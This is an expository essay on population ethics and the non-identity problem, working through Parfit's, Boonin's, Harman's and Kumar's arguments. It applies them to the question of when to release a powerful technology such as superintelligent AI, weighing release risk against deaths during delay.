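# Population ethics, the non-identity problem and the pace of technological development

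## How the pace of technology changes who will exist

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with choices that affect how many people will ever live and who they will be. In most moral reasoning, we take the population as given and consider how an act helps or harms the people in it. That works for a doctor choosing between two treatments, but not for a couple deciding whether to have another child. It also doesn't work for two government decisions that the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives as examples in *Population axiology*: whether to fund condom distribution, and how far to stop climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can support.

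Decisions about the pace of technology also affect who will exist, though less obviously. Adopting a powerful technology ten years earlier changes when people in a society work, travel, marry and have children, and therefore which children they have. If the technology is dangerous enough, its timing may also determine whether there are any later generations.

This makes it hard to explain what is wrong with a choice that gives future people worse lives when those people would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. According to Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Robert Adams, Derek Parfit and Thomas Schwartz independently discovered the underlying argument.

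### Why timing matters to identity

Every person grew from a particular ovum and a particular sperm, one of many millions. If a couple conceives a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm will almost certainly fertilise the ovum, and the child will have different genes. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) inferred from this what he called the Time-Dependence Claim, which holds that if your parents had not conceived a child when they did, you would in fact never have existed.

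A child from the same ovum but a different sperm would share some of your genes, and Parfit thought there might be no answer to whether that child would have been you. He therefore made his claim more cautious by widening the margin to a month, by which time the ovum would also be different.

The words "in fact" matter here because philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person in different possible histories. On the Origin View, Immanuel Kant could only have grown from the pair of cells he grew from. On the Descriptive View, Kant is whoever has Kant's most important distinctive properties, such as having written the *Critique of Pure Reason*, and he could have had other parents. Although holders of these views disagree about what could have happened, they can agree about what would have happened if Kant's mother had not conceived that month, which is all Parfit needs. No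 child would have grown from those two cells, and nobody else would have written the *Critique* unless history was somehow bound to supply a substitute.

*An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* disputes the starting point, the thesis that nobody could have had other parents. A single mutation in a stretch of DNA that has no function would not plausibly turn an embryo into someone else, so identity cannot depend on having an exact set of genes. Clinics can also freeze eggs and sperm and combine them decades later. The paper adds that the non-identity problem arises only if there is no possible history in which the same person exists under the other policy, because if there is one, we can compare how that person fares under each policy.

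That last step seems too demanding. A society comparing two policies needs to know what would happen under each, and the bare possibility that clinics might reassemble the same embryos for generation after generation does not change the forecast. Frozen gametes do matter in individual cases, where a woman who waits could perhaps have the same child later. To refute the general claim, a critic would need a plausible view on which children conceived at different times, from different cells, would usually be the same person. Parfit considered one such view, on which Kant was Kant because he was his mother's first child. But the same reasoning implies that Parfit, the second of three children, would have been his younger sister if his mother had not conceived when she conceived him.

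### How a small change spreads

Kavka called this dependence on accident the "precariousness" of existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out that it extends well beyond a person's parents, because if any more distant ancestor had acted differently, that person would almost certainly never have lived.

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) use a drive to the supermarket to show how ordinary actions change who will exist. The extra car very slightly slows or speeds other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm reaches the egg. They call an action "identity-affecting" if it changes which people ever live.

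They also estimate that, if people have one child each on average, an action that affects 700,000 person-days has probably altered a conception. This threshold looks conservative. A life of eighty years contains about 29,000 days, so 700,000 person-days should include about two dozen conceptions, which allows for many disturbances that make no difference. A single trip to buy milk may still fall short of the threshold, but a technology that changes the daily routine of a million people exceeds it on the first day.

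During the British miners' strike of 1974, television closed down an hour early. Parfit remarked in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* that this affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. Each child born as a result goes on to delay other people's journeys, take jobs that others would have held and marry people who would have married someone else, which shifts later conceptions in turn. In 1984 Parfit compared the growing share of people who owe their existence to a policy to ripples spreading in a pool. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), he noted that these effects, unlike ripples, do not diminish as they spread.

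Changes in who exists would spread through later generations even if a different sperm did not always make a different person. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a child conceived from the same ovum but a different sperm is the same person. That child would still have different genes, and quite probably different friends and a different spouse, so that child's own children would be different people on any plausible view.

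Parfit first suggested that two policies would lead to wholly different populations after two centuries, and in 1984 he suggested three. These were plausible assumptions, not calculations. To illustrate them, he asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Presumably very few could, since railways changed where people lived and whom they met for several generations before anyone now alive was born.

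Parfit's estimates assume that everyone alive at the time of the choice will be dead after two or three centuries. If a technology allowed those people to live far longer, some would still be alive under either policy, so the two populations would overlap. The estimates would then hold only for people born after the choice.

### Same people, same number, different number

Parfit sorted choices into three kinds by comparing the people who would ever live in each outcome. In a same-people choice, exactly the same people would ever live in both outcomes. A same-number choice affects who exists but not how many, and a different-number choice affects both.

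Three women in Parfit's 2017 paper illustrate the difference:

- Ruth is pregnant, and without a painless treatment her child will die of a disease at forty instead of living to eighty. Since the child exists either way, Ruth faces a same-people choice.
- Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the disease and die at forty. If she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Hers is a same-number choice.
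- Sarah can only have children with the disease, and must decide whether to have a child at all. She faces a different-number choice.

A same-people choice can affect people who do not yet exist. Parfit imagined a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands. Parfit assumed that the same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank, so the choice affects what happens to the victims but not who they are.

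Strictly speaking, few choices leave the future population unchanged. If a drive to the supermarket can change who is born, perhaps a short walk can as well. Parfit granted that very many choices affect both the identities and the number of future people, but held that we can ignore effects whose character we cannot predict and treat most such choices as same-people choices. By 2017 he distinguished the two effects more sharply. We usually cannot tell whether an act will raise or lower the number of people who ever live, but we can much more easily predict that different people will live. Parfit also divided same-number cases into "pure" ones, in which nobody exists in both outcomes, and "mixed" ones, in which some people do. Almost every real policy choice of this type is mixed, because the people making it exist in both outcomes.

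### Well-being and two ways to compare outcomes

A person's well-being level in an outcome measures how good or bad that outcome is for that person. Greaves notes that writers on the subject nearly always use lifetime well-being, which covers a whole life rather than a single year or mood. Comparisons of well-being need not be precise. Parfit assumed only that some people can be worse off than others, to varying degrees, and that there may be no exact answer to how much worse off they are.

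A life worth living is one that is good on the whole for the person who lives it, though it can include a great deal of suffering. Theorists generally set the zero point on a numerical scale of well-being at the threshold where life becomes worth living, so a life below zero is bad for the person who lives it.

On a narrow person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse, or an act wrong, only if some particular person is worse off as a result. Ruth would make her child worse off by refusing treatment, but Clare would not make hers worse off by conceiving now, because that child would otherwise never have existed.

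An outcome-based view ranks outcomes by how well the lives in them go, whoever lives them. On such a view, Clare's waiting can therefore be better, even though it gives no child a better life than that same child would otherwise have had. The best-known version is the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being.

### A technology to release now or later

Suppose a society has developed a powerful technology and can release it now or wait. If the release succeeds, people will live much longer and better lives. If it fails, it causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The release risk, the probability that release at a given date causes such a catastrophe, is 20% today. Each year of safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, so after *t* years the risk is 0.20 × 0.9^*t*.

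The shape of this example comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where the technology is artificial intelligence far beyond human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes, as here, that risk falls at a steady relative rate while people go on dying of ordinary causes. He puts those deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Holding that number constant gives a rough picture of what changes with delay:

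| Years of delay | Release risk | Further fall in risk from one more year | Ordinary deaths during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0 percentage points | none |
| 5 | 11.8% | 1.2 points | about 310 million |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.7 points | about 620 million |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.2 points | about 1.2 billion |

Each extra year of waiting adds less safety than the year before, while people keep dying at the same rate. Even a successful release might not prevent all of those deaths, so they can't all be attributed to waiting. When to release depends on whose lives count and how, so the table alone isn't enough to determine it.

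For people alive now, the decision works like a same-people choice. They exist whatever the society does, so the timing of the release affects only how long and how well they live. An early release exposes them to a higher risk of catastrophe, but many of them, especially the old and the gravely ill, will die before a late one.

The children of the coming decades are in a different position. People will have children whether a successful release happens today or in ten years, and we can suppose that the number who ever live is the same. (This is a simplification, since much longer lives could well change how many children people have.) But different children will be born, because the technology changes the timing of conceptions on a vast scale once it reaches hospitals, workplaces and homes, and a later release postpones these changes by ten years. With respect to these children, society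 is making a same-number choice, in some ways like Clare's. A child born into the improved world after an early release is a different person from any child who would have been born during the delay.

Other people will exist only if there is no catastrophe. If release goes wrong and causes extinction, everyone who would have been born afterwards will never exist. There could be an enormous number of these people; Parfit wrote of what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. Waiting ten years raises the chance of a successful release from 80% to 93%, if nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. The society therefore faces a different-number choice, and the difference in numbers could be far larger than in any decision about family size or energy policy.

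The last two groups overlap. A girl born thirty years after a successful release counts among the children of the coming decades when we compare two successful futures, and among the people whose existence depends on humanity's survival when we compare success with extinction. Children born during a delay are also hard to classify, because they are merely possible people when the decision is made but are alive by the release date, with as much to lose from a failure as anyone else.

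Parfit's two questions apply to pairs of outcomes, and each pair gets only one label. A decision about pace involves at least four outcomes, because either an early or a late release may succeed or fail. Different people live in the two successes, and the number of people who ever live depends on whether a release succeeds or causes extinction. No pair involves exactly the same people, but each includes everyone alive now, and for them the question is how their own lives will go. In this sense, a decision about pace is a same-people, a same-number and a different-number choice at once.

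Bostrom uses "person-affecting" for an analysis confined to the interests of people who already exist. A narrow person-affecting view in Parfit's sense also includes the interests of future people who would exist on either policy, like the victims of the leaking tank. For a technology that affects everyone's daily life, the two cover almost the same people, because hardly anyone conceived more than a short time after an early release would also have been conceived if the society had waited.

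## The non-identity problem, premise by premise

We can accept that a policy changes who will be born without drawing any moral conclusion from it. Lawlor calls this fact about who exists the non-identity effect, and keeps the name "non-identity problem" for the moral puzzle it creates. The puzzle comes from a short argument about a policy that benefits people now and damages the lives of people born much later:

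1. Without the policy, the people who later suffer from it would never have existed.
2. Their lives are worth living, in spite of what the policy does to them.
3. So the policy makes none of them worse off.
4. An act that makes no one worse off is not wrong.
5. So the policy is not wrong.

The third line also assumes that a life worth living is no worse for the person who has it than never existing. The conclusion further requires that the policy makes nobody else worse off, which is why the standard cases give the present generation a small gain.

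Premise 4 is the narrow person-affecting view applied to acts. The counterpart for outcomes is that one outcome can't be worse than another if it is worse for no one. Parfit rejected both claims, but some philosophers reject only the claim about outcomes. They hold that a policy can make things go much worse without being wrong.

### Depletion, the Risky Policy and a hasty release

In Parfit's Depletion case, a community can either use up certain resources or conserve them. If it uses them up, people will have a slightly higher quality of life for three centuries. For many centuries after that, the quality of life will be much lower than it would have been under Conservation, because people will have to find substitutes for the lost resources. These later people are badly off only compared with the people who would have lived instead. In Greater Depletion, they live about as well as people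 will on average over the coming century, and in Lesser Depletion they live much better than we do now.

By then, everyone alive owes their existence to Depletion. Philosophers disagree about whether causing someone to exist can benefit that person, but the argument works on either view. If it can, Depletion benefited these people. Even if it can't, Depletion wasn't worse for them, because a life worth living is not worse for someone than never having existed.

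Some writers conclude that Depletion has no bad effect. Parfit thought nobody could conclude this about the Risky Policy, in which a community buries nuclear waste where there is no danger of an earthquake for the next few centuries. The policy raises the standard of living somewhat for a hundred years. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease, which has no symptoms until it kills them at about forty. Their lives are still worth living, and none of them would have existed under the safe policy.

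In his earlier paper on energy policy, Parfit compared this with the leak caused by the lazy technician, whose victims would have existed anyway. Does that difference between the cases remove the objection, weaken it, or leave it unchanged?

We can adapt the Risky Policy to the society deciding when to release its technology by making the result of a bad release a delayed injury instead of an existential catastrophe. Releasing now gives living people longer and better lives, but leaves in place a flaw that ten more years of safety work would have removed. Three centuries later, the flaw kills thousands of people at about the age of forty. We also assume, as Parfit did with the radiation, that the flaw affects only people conceived after the choice. Otherwise the victims might include some of today's people, kept alive for centuries by the technology, who would have been better off if the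 society had waited. None of the actual victims would have existed if the society had waited, so the argument implies that the hasty release was not wrong.

This version leaves out extinction, which would prevent later lives instead of shortening them and so raises questions about numbers.

### Would the same people have existed anyway?

The first premise relies on the link between a person's identity and the time of conception. *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* attacks the reasoning behind that link. Philosophers who think that nobody could have come from a different egg and sperm usually argue that a thing's causal origin makes it the thing it is. But in one kind of fertility treatment, a clinician injects a single sperm into the egg with a syringe. The syringe is part of the child's causal origin too, yet a different syringe would not have produced a different child. Defenders of the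 link therefore need a reason for singling out the egg and sperm, and the paper argues that the obvious reasons beg the question.

This is a fair challenge to the claim about what is possible, but it weakens the premise much less, because the premise requires only that other people would in fact have existed. Melinda Roberts, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the problem, asks whether she could have been her father's first-born child if he had never met her mother. She grants that someone could construct a theory on which the answer is yes, but doubts that we have to accept it.

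Roberts has a different objection, which concerns probability and does not dispute the facts about conception. Take Harry, who is born four centuries after a community chooses Depletion. His chance of existing under Conservation seems minute, but given what anyone knew just before the choice, so was his chance of existing under Depletion. Suppose, for illustration, that it was one in a trillion either way, and that his life would contain 40 units of well-being under Depletion and 80 under Conservation. His expected well-being (probability multiplied by value) is then twice as high under Conservation. Roberts concludes that Depletion did make things worse for Harry. She measures this by how well off he could have been, since the laws of physics allowed the same conception under Conservation.

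Roberts seems right that the odds were about equal beforehand. But the calculation gives the same result for the countless possible people who are never born under either policy, so we learn very little from it about Harry in particular. In effect, it compares the prospects of whoever exists under Depletion with those of whoever exists under Conservation. It also doesn't cover a case like Clare's, because the child she conceives now had no chance of a life without the disease. Roberts accepts this limit and suggests that we may be less sure that such choices are wrong. Parfit expected most people to think that Clare ought to wait.

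### In what sense "her child" is worse off

It sounds natural to tell Clare that conceiving now would be worse for her child. Parfit examined this way of speaking through the case of a girl who has a child at fourteen. She gives her son a bad start in life, though his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she could have given a different child a better start. Before the birth, "her child" can mean any child she might have. Once her son is born, the phrase naturally refers to him, and her decision was not worse for him.

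Philosophers call a reading of a phrase *de re* if it refers to a particular individual, and *de dicto* if it refers to whoever fits the description. A football club that sells its goalkeeper and signs a better one has improved its goalkeeper *de dicto* but not *de re*, because neither player has become better.

Caspar Hare's *Voices from another world* (2007) bases a "role-affecting" approach to non-identity cases on the *de dicto* reading. A woman who conceives while recovering from an illness, when she could have waited and had a healthier child, makes things worse *de dicto* for her child. On the same reading, Depletion is worse for the people of later centuries, whoever they turn out to be.

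The *de dicto* reading of "worse for her child" does describe a concern we expect from people in certain roles. A public health official should want next year's infants to be healthy, and it would be odd to complain that the official had no particular infants in mind. But this reading doesn't show that anyone is a victim. Parfit compared the two readings to two ways a general might ensure that his side always wins. He could win his battles, or he could change sides whenever he was about to lose, and only the first shows military skill. The two readings likewise state different facts, and the familiar principle against making people worse off covers only the *de re* one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an explanatory gap.

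To fill the gap, Parfit proposed the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q, which openly compares different people. Q applies when two outcomes would contain the same number of people, and counts it as bad if the people who actually live have worse lives than the others would have had. Q gives the same verdicts as the *de dicto* reading on Clare and on Depletion, without suggesting that a particular person has lost anything. Neither is much help when the numbers differ. If a couple could have no children or three, for example, "their child" does not refer to one person in each outcome.

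Parents may find one implication of Q hard to accept. If it would be better if the girl waited, then years later it is still true that it would have been better if she had waited and had another child instead of her son. Parfit thought he could accept this even if he were the son. This implication doesn't mean that the son's existence is bad, or that a mother who loves him ought, all things considered, to regret having him.

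### Can an act be wrong if it is worse for no one?

Sarah and Clare each knowingly have a child who will die of a disease at forty after a good life. Most people would think Sarah does nothing wrong, since any child of hers would have the disease. Clare, however, could easily have had a different child who would have lived to eighty. Parfit argued in 2017 that if Clare acts wrongly, this must be the reason, because she treats her child the same way Sarah treats hers.

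Parfit used this comparison to argue against explaining the wrong by appeal to the child's rights, or to kinds of harm that leave nobody worse off. Anyone who thinks that Sarah too wrongs her child can reject the comparison, but must then condemn many parents who knowingly pass on a serious disease.

We might still doubt premise 4 because people can deserve blame for harming someone who ends up no worse off. Suppose a careless driver causes you to lose a leg, and a year later the injury keeps you out of a war in which you would have died. The driver is still to blame, but Parfit pointed out that the driver could not have known about the war. A community that has understood the non-identity problem knows in advance that the Risky Policy won't be worse for the people it kills. The community is more like a surgeon who scars a patient's face to save the patient's sight. However, the surgeon's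 patient clearly benefits, while philosophers dispute whether existence is a benefit.

Parfit considered whether it might be better to conceal the problem from officials who decide about nuclear energy, if philosophers could find no better explanation of what is wrong with the Risky Policy. Officials who falsely believed the policy would be worse for future people might be more likely to make the right decision.

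### The two medical programmes

The Risky Policy is a collective choice, while the technician's neglect is one man's laziness, so the two cases differ in more than the identity of the victims. Parfit therefore designed a case in which almost nothing else varies. Two rare conditions, J and K, can each cause the same disability in a woman's child. The disability is not trivial, but life with it is well worth living. If a pregnant woman has J, a simple treatment protects her child. K has no treatment but always disappears within two months, so a woman with K can avoid the disability only by waiting to conceive. Together, the conditions lead to 2,000 disabled children a year.

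There is enough money for only one of two screening programmes. Testing during pregnancy would let doctors find and treat condition J, so 1,000 children a year would be born without a disability they would otherwise have had. Testing before conception would find condition K, leading 1,000 couples a year to have a different child, without the disability. Cancelling the pregnancy programme would be worse for 1,000 people a year, but cancelling the preconception programme would be worse for none of the children, because those born with the disability would otherwise never have existed.

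Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. Whichever one is cancelled, the same number of people will later have the disability. The people who could have been cured would be no worse off than the others, since he stipulated that they never learn a cure was possible. Curing them would make them luckier than the other group, but they have no stronger claim to be cured. He added that testing before conception would be the better programme if it worked in a few more cases.

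On the No-Difference View, a bad effect on future lives counts just as much when it is worse for no one. On a two-tier view, we have a moral reason to avoid such effects, but a weaker one than if they made particular people worse off. Jeff McMahan has supported a view of this kind. On the two-tier view, we should prefer pregnancy testing to preconception testing when both would prevent the same number of cases, and prefer preconception testing only when it would prevent sufficiently more.

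Someone who holds a two-tier view can say that Parfit's stipulation hides a complaint without removing it. A person whose mother had J could truly say, "You could have cured me", whether or not they ever find out, but nobody whose mother had K could. Parfit replies that the missed cure doesn't make the disability any harder to live with. The dispute is therefore about whether a true complaint matters apart from how well people's lives go. The medical programmes isolate that question, but it's not clear that they settle it.

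The answer could affect when a technology should be released. Suppose that releasing it now would save 1,000 living people and later kill 1,500 people who would not otherwise have existed, and that each death takes away the same number of good years. On the No-Difference View, the later deaths outweigh the lives saved. If effects that are worse for no one get half weight, the 1,500 deaths count as 750, and the lives saved outweigh them. A two-tier view needs a weight of this kind, and it's hard to see how its supporters would choose one.

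Parfit thought that the non-identity problem was important whether or not identity makes a moral difference. If it does, we have less reason to avoid policies that damage the further future. If it doesn't, many moral theories are mistaken, because they imply or assume that it does.

### What people think when someone asks them

When Parfit first thought about the problem, he assumed that most people would accept the No-Difference View. By 2017 he had acknowledged that this had not happened. His evidence was the reactions of people who had thought about the problem, most of them presumably philosophers.

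In January 2017, researchers surveyed a wider group, readers of the online magazine Aeon. Of the 1,313 people who began the survey, 763 finished. Half had a graduate degree, 47% had studied philosophy at university, and 20% had already read about the non-identity problem. Respondents had to choose between two ways of reducing the harm from Zika, a virus that can cause brain abnormalities and intellectual disability in children whose mothers catch it during pregnancy. Mosquito repellent would protect children who were going to exist anyway, while contraception would let women delay pregnancy and have different children later. The researchers stipulated that the programmes would be equally effective and cost the same.

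At first, 52% preferred repellent, 37% preferred contraception and 11% had no preference. The researchers then explained the non-identity problem and asked again. The average answer moved slightly towards repellent, from 4.26 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale, mainly because some supporters of contraception became neutral. The share with no preference rose to 19%.

Few people gave identity as a reason. In their written comments after the explanation, 16% of those who preferred repellent mentioned it, as did 32% of those who preferred contraception. Most of these people said it hadn't influenced them (66% and 95% respectively). Supporters of repellent more often objected that contraception would limit reproductive freedom. Before the explanation, about half of all respondents said they would switch if the other programme prevented up to 100 additional cases, though 28% said they would never switch.

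The survey also included two of Parfit's cases. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether the fourteen-year-old girl acted wrongly, but most thought that Depletion would be wrong. By the researchers' count, 81% appeared to think that Depletion would harm people, although it would leave nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. 47% appeared to think that the girl's decision caused harm.

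We would expect these answers if people accepted the No-Difference View, but also if they hadn't followed the argument and still imagined the same future people under both policies. Some respondents seem to have misunderstood other parts of the survey, since a fifth of those who preferred contraception said that it would be more effective, despite the stipulation. The respondents were also unusually well educated and chose to take part. The results suggest that identity plays little role when such people choose between health programmes, but they are weaker evidence about what people would think once they fully understood the problem.

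### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers think the argument succeeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Heyd holds that we can't meaningfully compare a person's life with that person never existing. On his view, creating someone can never make that person worse off, even if the life is miserable, so he doesn't need the premise that the victims' lives are worth living. He calls these choices "genethical", meaning that they are neither wrong nor permissible.

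Heyd can still condemn many damaging policies because of their effects on other people. If a man buries broken glass in a wood before he conceives a child, this may affect which child he has, but a neighbour's child who would have existed anyway can still cut a foot on the glass. Heyd can therefore object to a hasty release that injures people already alive, but he has no objection on behalf of people conceived later, however terrible their lives, and few people will accept that.

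David Boonin's *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014) limits the conclusion to lives that are at least worth living. His version of Clare is Wilma, who conceives a child with a disability to avoid the inconvenience of taking some pills first. Boonin admits that it seems implausible that she does nothing wrong. He finds it harder still to say this about a society whose choice of a risky energy policy kills tens of thousands of people five centuries later. But he argues that every other solution is less plausible.

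Boonin also tries to explain why the conclusion seems so implausible. In ordinary life, an act that leads to people being badly off has nearly always made someone worse off. According to Boonin, we have trouble keeping in mind that non-identity cases are exceptions, so we see wrongdoing where there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that people who have the distinction clearly in mind still think Depletion wrong. That doesn't refute Boonin, since an optical illusion can also persist after we know how it works. But we can show that an optical illusion is one by measuring the lines, while Boonin's evidence that we are mistaken about Depletion is an argument whose fourth premise is the claim in dispute.

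Many courts have followed similar reasoning. In a "wrongful life" suit, a child with a serious genetic disorder sues medical staff who failed to warn the parents of the risk or to use the available tests properly. If the staff had taken proper care, the parents could have had a different child. Most courts have rejected such claims because the negligence did not leave this child worse off.

To make his conclusion easier to accept, Boonin compares Wilma to a rich person who declines to give charity a fairly small sum that would save a distant child's life. Things go much worse than they might have, yet most people would not call this wrong. Boonin thinks we can plausibly say the same about Wilma. Parfit treated this as Boonin's main example, although Boonin wrote to tell him it was not.

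In reply, Parfit proposed that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some alternative would not be worse for anyone, violate anyone's rights or have any other moral flaw. If taking the pills would be no burden to Wilma, she has no excuse for conceiving the child with the disability, even though doing so is worse for no one. If taking them would be a serious burden, the comparison with charity may show that she is free to refuse, but then the burden excuses her, not the absence of a victim. This seems to be a good answer to Boonin. It shows how someone could reject premise 4 without holding that we must always do whatever has the best outcome.

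However, Parfit's principle does not by itself condemn the Risky Policy, because the safe policy would leave the present generation with a slightly lower standard of living. To condemn it, we must add that a small gain in comfort can't justify thousands of deaths, which hardly anyone would deny. A hasty release is a much harder case if people will die of ordinary causes while the society waits. Even someone who entirely rejects Boonin's position might think that saving those people justifies the later injuries.

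## Rights, harms and complaints of people not yet conceived

Boonin thinks the Risky Policy is permissible and Parfit thinks it is wrong, but neither gives any weight to a complaint from the people it kills. Suppose the radiation kills a woman at forty because people centuries earlier wanted a slightly higher standard of living. Intuitively, they wronged her, and several philosophers defend this intuition while accepting that she would never have existed under the safe policy. They argue that an act can harm a person, violate her rights or be impossible to justify to her, even if it doesn't make her worse off. If any of these arguments succeeds, the victims of a hasty release have a complaint of their own.

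### Harm without a comparison

Harming people, on the usual account, means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but on a non-comparative account it is enough to put them in a condition that is bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from Seana Shiffrin's 1999 work, in which a gold bar falls from the sky and hits you on the head. The blow harms you, even if the gold more than makes up for it. Surgery to save a patient's sight prevents something worse, whereas the gold is only a bonus. Creating someone seems more like dropping the gold, because nobody is badly off before being conceived.

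Elizabeth Harman defends a view of this kind in *Can we harm and benefit in creating?* (2004), where she applies it to a case she calls Radioactive Waste Policy. According to her later paper *Harming as Causing Harm* (2009), causing people pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death is enough to harm them. A society that releases a technology with a lethal flaw therefore harms the people whom the flaw kills three centuries later.

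But by this condition all parents harm their children, because everyone who is born will suffer some pain and eventually die. Waiting ten years would also lead to many painful lives and deaths. Harman therefore needs a way to tell which harms are justified. Her test, as Mogensen explains in *Staking Our Future*, is whether the agent could have produced parallel benefits without parallel harm. By waiting, the society could have had successors with equally good lives and no flaw to kill them.

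In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser examines a narrower account, on which you harm people only if you stand in an appropriate relation to the harm they suffer. He thinks this can explain how those who choose the Risky Policy harm its victims, but asks whether it also covers parents who conceive a disabled child. The cases seem to differ, because sealing the leaking waste after the victims were born would have let those same people live longer, while a child with an incurable genetic disorder never had the prospect of a life without it.

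A hasty release is like the waste in this respect, because later engineers might still find and remove the flaw. Once particular people exist, leaving the flaw in place makes them worse off in the ordinary sense, so a society that released the technology too early would still owe them a repair.

*Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* accepts that polluters harm future people in a non-comparative sense, but calls this a partial solution because our harm-based reasons not to pollute would still be weaker than we intuitively believe. Harman herself allows that a harm is harder to justify if it also makes its victim worse off. Her view therefore seems to imply that a hasty release for the sake of comfort is wrong, but it comes close to a two-tier view when the release would save lives.

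### Rights that a person's origin violates

Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract with a wealthy man to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave, in return for $50,000. Without the contract, they would have had a different child or none, and Kavka stipulated that the slave's life would be worth living. Most people are outraged on the child's behalf, and a natural explanation is that everyone has a right not to be a slave.

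James Woodward argued that an act can violate a person's right even if it turns out well for them. In his example, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith an airline ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it was still unfair and insulting. This example has the same weakness as the one about the careless driver who keeps you out of a war, since the agent did not know that the plane would crash, whereas the couple can know that their child would not otherwise exist.

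Parfit's main objection was that the victims would waive such a right. He would not regret it if his mother had knowingly conceived him with a condition that would shorten his life, and he would waive any right that his existence made impossible to fulfil. Doctors reason similarly when they operate on an unconscious patient who would obviously consent. David Velleman replies that being glad to be born is not the same as waiving a birthright.

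Parfit's objection is strongest when nobody could ever have fulfilled the right for that person. It is weaker for Kavka's slave, whose owner could free him tomorrow. The slave can be glad to exist and still insist on his freedom. Similarly, the victims of a hasty release could welcome their lives without giving anyone permission to kill them at forty. Somebody could have respected their right not to die from other people's recklessness after they were born.

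An appeal to rights may also imply that too many acts are wrong. Harman describes an enslaved married couple in the American South in 1800 who want children. Any child of theirs will also be enslaved. If conceiving a child into slavery violates the child's rights, the couple act wrongly, a conclusion many people find hard to accept. We could say that only the slaveholder violates the child's rights, because only the slaveholder keeps the child enslaved. That answer wouldn't excuse a society that releases a flawed technology, because the society itself creates the danger.

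### What we could justify to whoever lives later

In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a theory of what people owe to each other, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle because of what it would mean for them, but not because it would lower total well-being. At first sight, this offers little to the victims of the Risky Policy, who would not exist if everyone had followed a stricter principle.

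Kumar's *Risking Future Generations* (2018) develops an answer he first proposed in 2003. When we ask whether people could reject a principle, we can't consult every individual it might affect, so we consider standpoints, such as that of a pedestrian or a patient, and ask what anyone in that position would typically have reason to want. "Someone living three centuries from now" is also a standpoint. Different people will occupy it under different policies, but whoever they are, they will have reason not to want to die at forty. On Kumar's view, a policy that exposes them to this danger for small benefits to us wrongs the particular people who come to occupy the standpoint.

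Kumar also answers the objection about waiving rights, by arguing that the later people can blame the choosers even though they can't wholly regret a choice to which they owe their lives. Whether the choice was permissible depends on what the choosers could reasonably have expected it to mean for people in that position.

Kumar insists that duties to future people are owed to someone because we usually give duties owed to particular people priority over other considerations. If duties to later generations were merely impersonal, people could argue that we must protect the jobs of living workers before we deal with climate change.

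The argument is less decisive for a hasty release than for the Risky Policy, though. Kumar assumes the present generation gains only small benefits. If people will die while the society waits, the standpoint of someone dying now also matters, and that person's objection to waiting may be just as strong.

### Sarah, Clare and the child's complaint

Parfit's comparison of Sarah and Clare challenges all of these views. He held that, since both women treat their children alike, Clare's choice can only be wrong because a different child could have had a longer life.

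The best reply is that the same treatment can wrong one person and not another, depending on what justifies it. Suppose a man takes your ladder without asking, to reach someone trapped on a burning roof. Whether he wrongs you depends on whether he had a ladder of his own, although he does the same thing to you either way. Under Harman's test, similarly, Sarah can justify the early death by the good life that comes with it, because the only alternative was no child at all. Clare cannot, because she could have given just as much good to a child who would not die early.

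Mogensen objects that we don't always have to choose the option with parallel benefits and less harm. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients need not save the one who would recover without pain. But both patients already exist and need saving, so each has a claim to the doctor's help. No possible child has a claim on Clare to be conceived, so she leaves no such claim unmet if she chooses the longer life.

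Kumar's approach suggests another version of the reply. Someone will be Clare's child whether she waits or not, and anyone in that position has reason to prefer a principle under which she waits. If a principle forbade Sarah to conceive, nobody would be in the position of her child, so the principle would not improve things for anyone in that position. This explains the difference between the cases well, but it compares two possible children, as Parfit said we had to. The remaining disagreement is about whether the child who dies at forty is a victim.

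Mogensen doubts that someone in Clare's position has to wait. In his example, Hiroko will have a blind child if she conceives now and a sighted one if she waits a year. Most people think she is permitted to have a blind child rather than none, and to have no child rather than a sighted one. Mogensen asks why she would then not be permitted to have a blind child rather than a sighted one. He grants that permissions don't always combine in this way, and that it would be better if she waited. But he thinks anyone who says she must wait has to explain why, and he finds no explanation satisfactory.

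### Complaints about small risks

So far we have assumed that the flaw is certain to kill. In practice, a society would know only that an early release might leave such a flaw. Kumar argues that exposing people to an unjustified risk can wrong them even if no harm results. If a driver speeds past while you are teaching your child to ride a bicycle, you and your child both have a complaint, although neither of you is hurt.

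Kumar argues that a policy can put a person at risk even if she would not have existed without it, because risk depends on the evidence available at the time and on the group to which we assign her. We estimate a driver's risk of a fatal accident from what happens to drivers in general, without knowing who the driver is. We can estimate the risk to people living three centuries from now in the same way.

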